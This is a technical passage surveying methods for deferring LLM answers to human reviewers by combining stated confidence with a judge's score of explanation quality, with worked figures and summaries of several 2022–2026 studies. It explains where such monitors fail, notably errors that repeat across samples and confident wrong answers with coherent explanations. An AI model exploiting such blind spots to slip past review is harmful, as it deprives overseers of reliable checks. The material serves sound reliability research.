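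Confidence scores that predict errors worse than chance do not seem to be common. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence for predicting bad decisions was 0.48 for the smallest of five models and between 0.67 and 0.77 for the others. None of these figures is clearly below the chance level of 0.5. However, they combine answers with different explanation quality (Q), so a builder would need to repeat the check separately for answers with high and low Q.

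### Sums and products

Standardizing the scores removes any constant shift or stretch in Q, which solves the problem of strict and lenient judges. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) uses this method to combine stated confidence with a score for hedging in the reasoning trace.

But a sum gives a mismatch only a middling score, because its high confidence offsets its weak explanation. In the example, the standardized total is −4.1 for answers with two low scores, −1.6 for mismatches, −1.5 for low confidence with a good explanation, and +1.0 for two high scores. The two middle totals are almost equal, although the error rate is 40% for mismatches and 25% for low-confidence answers with good explanations. The sum ranks mismatches as riskier only because weak explanations (180) are slightly rarer than low-confidence answers (200), which gives a low Q slightly more weight. If weak explanations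 were more common than low-confidence answers, the order would reverse whatever the error rates, and the sum would catch no more errors than confidence alone.

Heng and Soh show that a weighted sum is the best possible rule when each score already measures the evidence for a right answer on a suitable scale and the two sources of evidence multiply. The second condition is roughly true when a low C and a low Q occur independently among right answers, and also among wrong ones.

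In their experiments, adding two scores improved selective classification, though neither score came from an explanation. For an image model, the area under the risk–coverage curve (multiplied by 100; lower is better) averaged 5.67 for the best single score and 5.01 for the best sum. For a text model that classified product reviews, it fell only from 12.2 to 11.9.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combined token-based uncertainty with disagreement among sampled answers and found that multiplying the two worked better than adding them. They argue that a sum understates how the two signals interact. But their product is large only when both signals indicate doubt, which makes it unsuitable for a gate meant to catch mismatches. A mismatched answer with C = 0.95 and Q = 0.30 has a product of 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, slightly less than the 0.04 for an answer with C = 0.60 and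 Q = 0.90. High confidence keeps the product small even when the explanation scores poorly, and in the example the product defers exactly the same 200 answers as a confidence threshold.

### A fitted model or two thresholds

A logistic model can learn how much each score should count. It estimates the log-odds of error, ln(p / (1 − p)), as:

b₀ + b₁C + b₂Q + b₃CQ

The last term is the interaction, which lets the effect of a weak explanation depend on confidence. In the example, low confidence alone multiplies the odds of error by 6.3, and a weak explanation alone multiplies them by 12.7. If the two effects simply multiplied, 81% of the answers with two low scores would be wrong, but 60% are, because the low scores tend to occur together among right answers. If they were independent among right answers, about 13 of those answers would have both, but 32 do. Real data could show the same pattern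 if hard questions lowered both confidence and explanation quality, even when the model got the answer right.

Without the interaction, the best-fitting model estimates error rates of about 67% when both scores are low, 34% when only confidence is high, 20% when only the explanation score is high, and 6% when both are high. It ranks the four groups correctly, so 200 reviews still catch 93 errors. However, a gate that applies the cost rule to these estimates could release answers it should defer. If an error costs 4.5 times as much as a review, the gate should defer answers with an error probability of 22% or more. It would release low-confidence answers with good explanations because their estimated error rate is 20%, but their actual rate is 25%.

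A fitted rule needs past cases with known answers, and it may not be worth the effort. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared a learned deferral rule with a threshold on the model's top probability, passing the deferred cases to a larger model. On 1,218 test prompts, it found no difference at any of four deferral rates. The confidence intervals excluded losses in combined accuracy greater than 0.48 percentage points and gains greater than 0.41. The choice of rule could matter on only a few prompts, so the learned rule also had little to learn from.

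Adding a score can make a rule worse. The healthcare benchmark tested a controller that used several signals, including indicators of the workflow's state. A version with only those indicators did as well as the full controller for four of the five models and better for the fifth.

The two-step rule needs much less data. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes such a gate for suggested diagnoses. The gate defers if confidence is below a threshold, if the symptoms do not support the diagnosis, or if the language of the notes makes an error more likely. The signals don't need a common scale, and a reviewer can see which condition caused the deferral.

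Every condition adds reviews, which is a problem when reviews are limited. In the example, low-confidence answers use up all 200 reviews, leaving none for mismatches. Deferring all 100 mismatches and a random half of the low-confidence answers would catch 79 errors, one more than the confidence gate catches. A real gate could do better by lowering its confidence threshold to defer only the riskiest low-confidence answers, but most of the benefit in this example comes from choosing among them by Q.

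A practical compromise is to keep two thresholds, measure the error rate in each of the four cells on past cases, and defer the cells with the highest error rates first. This gives the same result as the logistic model in the example and is easier to check and explain. However, it ignores score differences within a cell, so a fitted model is also worth trying when a builder has thousands of labelled cases.

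### When a mismatch deserves a review

With only 200 reviews available, each deferred mismatch replaces a low-confidence answer that has a good explanation. Those answers are wrong 25% of the time, so the swap catches more errors only if the mismatches are wrong more often than that. If the mismatches have an error rate of m, swapping 100 cases catches 100m − 25 more errors than the confidence gate does. That is 15 more errors if m is 40%, but 10 fewer if m is 15%.

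A weak explanation can therefore be a warning sign and still not justify a review. If 20% of the mismatches were wrong, they would be four times as likely to be wrong as high-confidence answers with good explanations, but reviewers would still catch more errors by continuing to review the low-confidence cases.

The break-even error rate for mismatches depends on how many answers reviewers can check. If they can check only 80, the best choice is the 80 answers with two low scores, unless more than 60% of mismatches are wrong. Q is still useful here, because those 80 answers contain 48 errors, whereas a random 80 of the 200 low-confidence answers would contain about 31. Once reviewers have covered all 200, the alternative to reviewing mismatches is reviewing ordinary high-confidence answers, of which only 5% are wrong, so almost any informative Q will help. Reviewing mismatches is therefore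 most valuable to an organisation that has time left after reviewing its low-confidence answers.

These figures depend on the assumptions that all errors are equally serious and all reviews take equally long. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, drop both assumptions. They multiply the risk of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divide by the cost of the review. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which some released answers are worth more than others. It proves that, under a limit on total risk, the best gate ranks cases by expected loss divided by expected reward.

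Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But a reviewer could correct about 102 of the answers selected by review value directly from the evidence supplied, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk. The experimenters inserted the errors and assigned each type a score for how fixable it was, so the result supports the principle but is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be in practice.

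The principle could favour deferring mismatches, because reviewers can find some contradictions between an explanation and an answer in seconds. If a mismatch took a third as long to review as a low-confidence case, the break-even error rate in the example would fall from 25% to about 8%. A mismatch caused by a subtle factual error could take longer to review than an ordinary case, which would raise the rate.

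Measuring the error rates takes a lot of data. A sample of 300 past cases with the same proportions as the example would contain 30 mismatches, 12 of them wrong, which gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 58% for their error rate. It would also contain 36 low-confidence answers with good explanations, 9 of them wrong, with an interval of about 14% to 41%. These intervals overlap so much that the builder could not tell which group to review first. Labeling cases from only these two groups is more efficient. About 150 from each would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 40% and 25%.

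## Does the explanation add anything to confidence? The evidence

An explanation score is worth adding to a gate only if it helps catch more errors with the same number of reviews. No published study seems to have tested this directly, with a gate that defers high-confidence answers when a judge gives their explanations a low score. Several similar studies combine a confidence figure with a measure of the model's explanation or reasoning trace, and most find that the combination predicts errors better than confidence alone. The gains are mostly modest and tend to be largest where the confidence figure alone predicted errors poorly.

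Many of these studies report only AUROC, which can rise without improving the gate because it also depends on how the score ranks answers that the gate treats alike. Suppose reviewers can check 20% of the answers. If a new score improves the ranking only among the other 80%, AUROC rises, but the gate defers the same answers and catches the same errors.

### Explanations that contradict the passage

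In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), Ye and Durrett proposed using a language model's bad explanations to find its wrong answers. They gave four early models questions about short passages, then checked whether each explanation was grounded in the passage, which they call factuality, and whether it supported the answer, a part of coherence they call consistency.

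InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was asked how many chapters an artist's best-known manga has. It explained that the manga has 64 and answered 64, but the passage gave that figure for a different manga. The explanation was consistent with the answer but not grounded in the passage. The model was also asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. Its explanation correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but it then answered Atzerodt, so the explanation was grounded but inconsistent with the answer.

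Grounding matched the correctness of the answer more often than consistency did in eight of ten combinations of model, task and prompt. On a synthetic task, grounding matched correctness in 89.6% of cases when InstructGPT explained its answer afterwards, compared with 66.5% when it explained first.

The design of the task suggests why. A typical passage lists people's jobs and friends, and the question asks who hangs out with a student. Only one person fits, so any explanation that supports a wrong answer has to misstate the passage. Explanations written after the answer supported it 95.2% of the time, so nearly every wrong answer came with a false statement. When the explanation came first, the model could write two true statements and then give an answer they did not support. Only 64.8% of those explanations supported the answer.

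We can calculate from Ye and Durrett's published rates how a gate would perform if it deferred to a human every answer with an ungrounded explanation, though they did not run one on these labels. HotpotQA questions require combining two passages, and the version used here also includes misleading passages.

| Task and order | Answers deferred | Errors caught | Right answers among those deferred |
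|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, explanation after | 48% | 92% | 14% |
| Synthetic, explanation before | 27% | 42% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, explanation after | 31% | 59% | 12% |
| HotpotQA, explanation before | 20% | 51% | 6% |

Deferring the same number of answers at random would catch a share of the errors equal to the share deferred, so all four gates would do better than chance. The HotpotQA results are impressive because almost every deferred answer would be wrong. But Ye and Durrett labelled those explanations by hand, which takes the human time that a gate is supposed to save. The labels also don't show whether deferring low-confidence answers would have caught the same errors.

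### Adding an automatic grounding score

To replace the hand labels, Ye and Durrett measured how many of an explanation's words appear in the source text. They tested whether this score improved on the model's probabilities.

The first test used E-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A calibrator adjusted the model's probabilities for the three labels:

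adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p contains the model's probabilities, v is the word-overlap score, W and b are fitted on labelled examples, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. The baseline was the same calibrator without v. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy was 65.4% for the baseline and 68.5% with the word-overlap score. With 32 examples, the baseline was slightly more accurate, at 64.4% compared with 64.2%.

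This comparison uses a proper confidence baseline but does not involve deferral. The calibrator can change the model's answer, and the reported accuracy covers all the answers. The test set had 250 examples, so the gain of 3.1 percentage points is about eight more correct answers.

Word overlap also probably doesn't measure explanation quality here. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman in a wheelchair following a toddler, and the second calls her his grandmother. The correct explanation for "neither" is that the woman may not be his grandmother. Only one of its seven words, "woman", appears in the first sentence, so a good explanation gets a very low score. The calibrator may have learned that low overlap goes with the label "neither", which would raise accuracy without identifying any bad explanations.

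The HotpotQA test is closer to what a gate does. A sentence's score is the largest share of its words found in any one paragraph, and an explanation's score is that of its lowest-scoring sentence. Ye and Durrett ranked the answers with and without the explanation's score and drew the coverage–accuracy curve, which is the risk–coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk. The area under the curve was 64.4 with the model's probability alone. When they combined the probability with the explanation's score, the area rose to 66.0 with 32 labelled examples for fitting and to 68.8 with 64 examples.

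The model's average accuracy was about 58%, so deferring in a random order would give an area of about 58, and a perfect order about 90. The explanation score therefore raised the model's advantage over random deferral from about 6 points to about 11. The gain was especially large at coverage below 50%. Adding a second language model's representation of the text instead raised the area only to 66.1.

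This is probably the most relevant result for a mismatch gate, because the study added an explanation score to a confidence figure and measured the effect on abstention. But the model is very old by current standards, and the area varied by about 3 points between sets of training examples. Ye and Durrett also chose the questions so that InstructGPT would get about half of them wrong, and the same score could perform quite differently in a deployed system with few errors.

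### Counting words of doubt

Pandey and colleagues tested a signal that takes less computation, on much newer models. Their method, SELFDOUBT, counts two kinds of words in a reasoning trace: hedges, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and checks, such as "verify" and "recheck". The hedge-to-verify ratio is h / (v + 1), where h is the number of hedges and v the number of checks. A trace with four hedges and one check has a ratio of 2, which falls to 0.5 if there are seven checks. A program builds each model's word list from 90 traces without knowing which answers were right. The method combines the ratio with stated confidence in a standardized sum.

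The ratio does not measure coherence. The two faulty explanations in the rice example contain no words of doubt, so both have a ratio of zero, the best possible value. SELFDOUBT can detect one kind of mismatch, in which a model states 95% confidence after a trace full of unresolved doubt, but it cannot detect a contradiction stated without doubt.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of reasoning questions, mostly multiple choice. Across the 21 pairings of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.745 for stated confidence, 0.751 for the ratio and 0.790 for the two together. The improvement from using both rather than stated confidence alone was statistically significant, but it came mainly from three of the models. The table averages the published results over the three question sets, with gains calculated before rounding.

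| Model | Stated confidence | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Both | Gain over stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.836 | −0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.841 | +0.003 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.810 | +0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.791 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.729 | 0.756 | 0.788 | +0.059 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.774 | +0.128 |
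| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.590 | 0.663 | 0.687 | +0.097 |

The ratio added almost nothing for the two models whose stated confidence already ranked answers well. It added a lot for Qwen3 4B, but the ratio alone did slightly better than the ratio combined with stated confidence. A builder with a strong model should therefore expect a gain much smaller than the average of 0.044.

Trace length, an even simpler signal, did almost as well. Combined with stated confidence, it gave an average AUROC of 0.775, and the difference from SELFDOUBT was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). SELFDOUBT did better on the four models that return full traces (0.798 against 0.766), but trace length was slightly ahead on the three that return only a summary (0.788 against 0.778). Much of the gain over stated confidence may therefore come from knowing roughly how hard the question was for the model, which many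 features of a trace could indicate.

### The SELFDOUBT deferral rule

Pandey and colleagues also turned their score into a two-stage gate. The gate first releases every answer whose trace contains no hedging, whatever the stated confidence. It then releases the remaining answers whose combined standardized score is at least zero and defers the rest.

The gate released 70.7% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were correct, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. At those rates, it would defer about 293 of every 1,000 answers and catch about 122 of the 195 errors. Deferring the same number at random would catch about 57.

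These figures show that the gate works, but not how much the trace contributes, because Pandey and colleagues do not give the accuracy of a plain confidence threshold at 70.7% coverage. They do compare the methods across all coverages by area under the curve, where higher is better. The area was 0.877 for stated confidence and 0.899 for the combined score, a significant difference. It was 0.894 for the full gate and 0.876 when the gate's second stage used stated confidence alone. The trace signal therefore improved deferral by roughly two percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the possible thresholds.

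The first stage performed very well on most models. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedging, and 96.1% of the answers in those traces (1,330 of 1,384) were correct. One annotator re-examined the 54 apparent errors and attributed 30 to grading problems or wrong answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions. The remaining eight were real errors, with an average stated confidence of 98%. The gate releases errors like these by design, because both of its signals indicate a good answer.

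However, usefulness varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedging in 53% of its traces, so the first stage could release more than half of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no hedging in only 7 of 775 traces, and only four of those seven answers were right, so Pandey and colleagues switched off the first stage for that model. They also warn that a prompt that discourages hedging, or adds phrases that sound like checking, could distort the ratio. They did not test this, so a builder who changes the prompt should measure the ratio's performance again.

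### A model whose text gives nothing away

The same three researchers later found a model on which SELFDOUBT barely works. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. The table gives the AUROC of several signals on factual questions and grade-school mathematics.

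| Signal | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The ratio was close to chance on factual questions, and in mathematics it added no information beyond response length. Sampling the model five times was far more informative on both tasks.

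They also checked whether anything visible in a single response could separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. They took 3,019 short answers with stated confidence of at least 80%, of which 2,161 were wrong, and measured 15 features, including length, readability, hedging and how specific the answer was. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.548. Xiong and colleagues got a similar result using surface features of explanations on medical exam questions.

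None of the 15 features came from a judge that checks the content, and many of the answers were too short to include an explanation worth checking. The result is strong evidence against easily computed text features for this model, but it does not show that a good judge would fail.

The audit also tested repeated sampling as a gate. On 103 factual questions, the app would release an answer only if the five samples agreed closely enough, with the threshold set on separate questions. The gate released 29 answers, 24 of them right. It withheld 54 of the 59 errors, but also 20 of the 44 right answers. Deferring 74 answers at random would have caught about 42 errors. For a model like this one, money is better spent on more samples than on text analysis.

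### Scoring the steps behind an answer

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) uses signals much closer to coherence and grounding. Its models are judges that break an evaluation into smaller checks before giving a verdict. VERDI calculates three scores from the reasoning the judge has already written: whether the steps agree with the verdict, how large the margin is among the judge's findings on individual claims, and how well the evidence supports them. A logistic model combines the three into one score, with no extra model calls.

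On three public benchmarks, this figure predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. On a production system at Indeed, the job-search company where the researchers work, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for rubrics about facts. These results are good evidence that the fit between steps and conclusion helps predict whether the verdict is right.

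The comparison with confidence is harder to interpret. For three Qwen3.5 judges, token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.32 to 0.49, while VERDI had 0.56 to 0.70. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the judge tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A builder who noticed this on past cases could reverse the score, turning 0.32 into 0.68 and 0.49 into 0.51. The reversed range is only a little below VERDI's. These judges are also a rare case in which ranking by the gap C − Q makes sense, because their high confidence was a warning sign.

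In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) measured whether a trace is heading towards an answer. They hid the options of multiple-choice questions from the model and had it reason through each question four times. A program converted overlapping 30-word stretches of the reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculated how close the next-to-last stretch was to each option. The closest option became the answer, and the distances determined its confidence score.

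For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.82 on medical and graduate-level science questions. The researchers left out the last stretch because it often just restates the answer. On the science questions, closeness in that stretch showed which option the model was about to choose, whether or not that option was correct. A judge that gives credit for a clear final statement could likewise mistake the model's commitment to an answer for evidence that the answer is correct.

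In a wider test with 18 combinations of models and questions, the researchers scored the most common sampled answer using both the trace measure and the share of samples that agreed. The trace measure had a higher AUROC by a median of 0.060, which suggests that the text contains information that counting answers misses.

They also combined the trace measure with stated confidence and a third score, called coverage, which reflects whether a separate model's list of possible answers includes the right one. The median AUROC rose to 0.78. This result is too optimistic as a guide to practice, because a judge model calculates coverage by comparing the list with the correct answer, which a deployed gate does not have. Stated confidence added significant information to the other two scores in only 6 of the 18 combinations, though it might have added more if coverage had not relied on the correct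 answer.

When none of the sampled traces had considered the right answer, both the trace measure and sample agreement scored the wrong answer higher than when the right answer had been considered but not chosen. The traces all went in one direction, as they do when the answer is right. Stated confidence partly avoids this weakness, since it did not rate these errors consistently higher or lower than the others. A gate that uses trace features should therefore keep stated confidence as well, even if it looks weaker on average.

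### Confidence in each claim

A model can also rate the claims behind an answer instead of the answer itself. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each item. If the average rating was at least 0.90, the model answered using the items it had accepted; otherwise it abstained. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

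With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models answered every question and got 13.1% wrong. With the gate, they answered 87.6% of the questions and got 8.9% of all questions wrong. All 11 models gave fewer wrong answers. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left wrong answers to about 11.5% of all questions, so the ratings carried information about which answers were wrong.

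Each model abstained on about 100 questions and would have got about 31 of them wrong, so a reviewer would have found an error in roughly one case in three. Şenol did not compare this with a threshold on ordinary stated confidence, which might have found as many errors with one model call instead of three. The ratings also seem saturated, since raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 increased abstentions only from 5.4% to 6.2% of questions, while the next step, to 0.90, increased them to 12.3%.

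### The choice of baseline

A weak baseline can make a new signal look much better than it is. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an example in which a model judges whether an answer is right. With Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, the judge's yes-or-no verdict had an AUROC of 0.582, while the probability of "yes" behind that verdict had an AUROC of 0.873. A new method with an AUROC of 0.80 would look like a large improvement on the verdict, but it would be worse than the probability the judge had already calculated.

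*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows the same problem with gates. It compares a model's check of its own answer with the likelihood of the answer's tokens. The table gives Qwen-7B's error rate when it released 80% of its answers on two question sets, one about school science and one about common misconceptions.

| Signal | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
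|---|---|---|
| Average token likelihood | 36.9% | 44.4% |
| Self-check | 27.1% | 39.5% |
| Summed token likelihood | – | 37.5% |

On the science questions, with 200 deferrals per 1,000 answers, the self-check would have caught about 78 more errors than average likelihood. On the misconception questions, it also beat average likelihood but did worse than the sum of the log-probabilities. A builder who had tested it only against the average would have added a second model call and got a worse gate than the sum provides. The self-check does not score an explanation, but any study of Q should also compare it with both baselines.

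Some signals in a reasoning trace can help predict whether the answer is right without anyone reading the text. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured how uncertain five small models were at each token. They summarised the resulting curve with features such as its slope and its average near the start, middle and end. Right answers tended to follow a steeper fall in uncertainty. On grade-school mathematics, the features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and the first 300 tokens were enough for 0.801. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from about chance to 0.80. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, also separated right from wrong traces using token confidence alone, and found the most useful information near the end.

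These studies mean that a fair test of Q needs a confidence baseline that includes the trace, at least where the builder can read token probabilities. Otherwise, the test may credit the judge with detecting uncertainty that a simple program could have measured with less compute. Neither study shows, however, that the words of an explanation are uninformative.

A second signal is most useful when it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first. In their work on entropy gates, Phillips and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54 between entropy and their classifier's scores on trivia questions. Combining the two helped least reliably on medical questions, which were the hardest and on which the classifier was difficult to calibrate. A judge without knowledge of the subject could cause the same problem.

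### What a direct test would need

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* also links early commitment to flaws in reasoning traces from 100 arithmetic puzzles. The model committed early in 83 traces, and 31 of those had a flaw, compared with 2 of the other 17. These counts don't show whether deferring the early-commitment answers would catch more errors than deferring the answers with the lowest confidence.

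A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers would collect answers with known outcomes, get C and Q for each in separate calls, and fit the deferral rules on half of the answers. They would then allow each rule the same number of reviews on the other half and count the errors caught. The rules should use the best available confidence figure alone, confidence with Q, and confidence with an easily computed signal such as trace length. Since a judge costs money, another rule should spend the same amount on a second sample from the model.

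It is hard to tell whether one rule is better than another with few labelled answers. In the invented example with 1,000 answers and 200 reviews, the best rule caught 93 errors and the confidence gate caught 78. Both caught the same 53 errors, only the best rule caught another 40, and only the confidence gate caught another 25. If the two rules were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. About 2,300 labelled answers would give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size. Ye and Durrett used 250 test examples per task, and SELFDOUBT used fewer than 800 answers per model, so studies of that size could easily miss a useful gain or report one that is due to chance.

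The table lists the main comparisons and whether each gain concerns deferral or only ranking.

| Study | Explanation signal | Baseline | Gain | Deferral or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Durrett, E-SNLI | Word overlap with the source | Calibrated probabilities | Accuracy 65.4% to 68.5% | Neither; the calibrator changed answers |
| Ye and Durrett, HotpotQA | Word overlap with the source | Answer probability | Area under the coverage–accuracy curve 64.4 to 68.8 | Deferral, averaged over all thresholds |
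| Pandey and colleagues, SELFDOUBT | Words of doubt and checking | Stated confidence | AUROC 0.745 to 0.790; area 0.877 to 0.899 | Both, with deferral averaged over all thresholds |
| Pandey and colleagues, on-device audit | Words of doubt and checking | Stated confidence | AUROC 0.529 to 0.555 (facts); 0.519 to 0.598 (mathematics) | Ranking |
| Qi and colleagues, Qwen3.5 judges | Fit between steps, evidence and verdict | Token probability | AUROC 0.32–0.49 to 0.56–0.70 | Ranking |
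| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Closeness of the trace to the answer | Agreement among samples | Median AUROC gain of 0.060 | Ranking |
| Şenol | Confidence in each supporting claim | Answering every question | Wrong answers 13.1% to 8.9% of questions | Deferral, but with no confidence gate for comparison |

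## Wrong answers that come with high confidence and a good explanation

A mismatch gate defers to a human only when the model's confidence and its explanation disagree. If a model gets one fact wrong and reasons correctly from it, it can give a wrong answer with high confidence and an explanation that supports it, and the gate will not send that answer to a human.

Under India's Specific Relief Act, if one party breaks a contract, the other can pay someone else to carry it out and recover the cost, but only after giving at least 30 days' written notice. Suppose a user asks whether a buyer who gave ten days' notice can recover the cost. The model writes, "The Act requires seven days' notice. The buyer gave ten days' notice, which is enough. The buyer can therefore recover the cost." It answers yes with 95% confidence. The first sentence is wrong, but the rest follows from it, and the explanation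 may even be faithful. A judge that does not know the 30-day rule could give this explanation a Q of 0.95, in which case the mismatch would be zero.

The seven-day rule comes from a real error reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026). The study gave ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. In a scenario where the buyer gave no notice, Perplexity invented a seven-day period and did not apply the 30-day rule. It made this mistake even though it searches the web before it answers.

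Of the three systems' 40 errors, 32 had confidence of 9 or 10, including all 19 of Meta AI's. A gate that deferred every answer with confidence below 9 would have released those 32 errors. The prompt told the systems to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence. John and colleagues did not score the explanations, so it is unclear how many of the 32 errors a judge would have caught.

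Even a judge with accurate legal knowledge might not trigger the gate. Under the rubric from Xiong and colleagues, a score of zero for evidence grounding lowers Q by only 0.225 (0.75 × 0.30). If the explanation gets full marks on the other axes, Q is 0.775 and the mismatch is 0.175, which is below a threshold of 0.20. A false fact that decides the answer should therefore set Q to zero, as a contradiction should.

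Sometimes the false premise does not appear in the explanation. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out the person or thing they refer to, so a model that answers has to assume one. Of these answers, 52.0% were wrong, and only 27 of 471 stated the assumption or noted the missing context. A judge that reads the explanation has no sentence to mark as false. The models' tone was little help either, since 75.3% of all wrong answers contained no hedging.

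A second check is also less useful when both checks fail for the same reason. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a confidence threshold and a judge would each catch 50 of them. Both checks would miss about 25 errors if their failures were independent, but as many as 50 if the same false beliefs caused both to fail.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Running the model again does not expose an error if it gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all give an answer with the same meaning. In its tests of open models on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

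The table shows how well four methods separated right answers from each kind of error. The ranges cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely those answers spread across the groups.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
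| P(True), the model's check of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fell below chance in six of the eight combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.461 for self-consistent errors and 0.882 for inconsistent ones. This failure was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors for consistency, while some right answers vary between samples. The other methods do not measure agreement, so their drop in performance is more informative. It suggests that a model's own signals are weaker evidence about these errors, although the probes still worked fairly well.

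Reasoning can make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Each model has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the result. The models answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode.

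For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If *n* answers are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular answer *a*, this chance is:

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, with three giving 12 and two giving 15. The chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, match is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.40. If all five gave 12, it would be 1.

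| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

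In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. The models make different errors in the two modes, so Althoubi repeated the test on questions that produced at least two wrong answers in each mode. The result held in all nine comparisons with enough questions. Many of the individual differences are imprecise, but their consistent direction is good evidence of the effect in these two models.

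Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. A gate that relies on agreement would therefore have fewer errors to catch with reasoning on, but the remaining ones would be harder to detect.

Althoubi also combined six signals in a linear model: a probe, token entropy, the log-probability of the answer, trace length, agreement among samples and hedging. For the 8B model, the weight on log-probability changed sign, from +0.129 with reasoning off to −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer therefore predicted error after adjustment for the other five signals. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. A builder who switches reasoning on should therefore refit the deferral rule.

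The combination was fitted on MATH-500. It improved on agreement alone by an average of 0.012 across all five question sets, but the average change on the four sets not used for fitting was −0.0003. It did worse than agreement for five of the eight models in the wider study. None of the six signals came from a judge that checked the explanation's claims, so this result does not rule out a gain from Q. It is a strong reason to test any fitted rule on a kind of question that was not used to fit it.

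### Can a reader tell that the answer is wrong?

A good judge or reviewer might still find a false premise by reading the explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure how well explanations support this task, which they call error verifiability. A rater, either a person or a model, first decides whether an answer is correct without seeing the explanation. A rater then decides again with the explanation. This gives four groups of answers:

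- wrong answers that the rater accepted without the explanation (FP)
- wrong answers that the rater rejected without it (TN)
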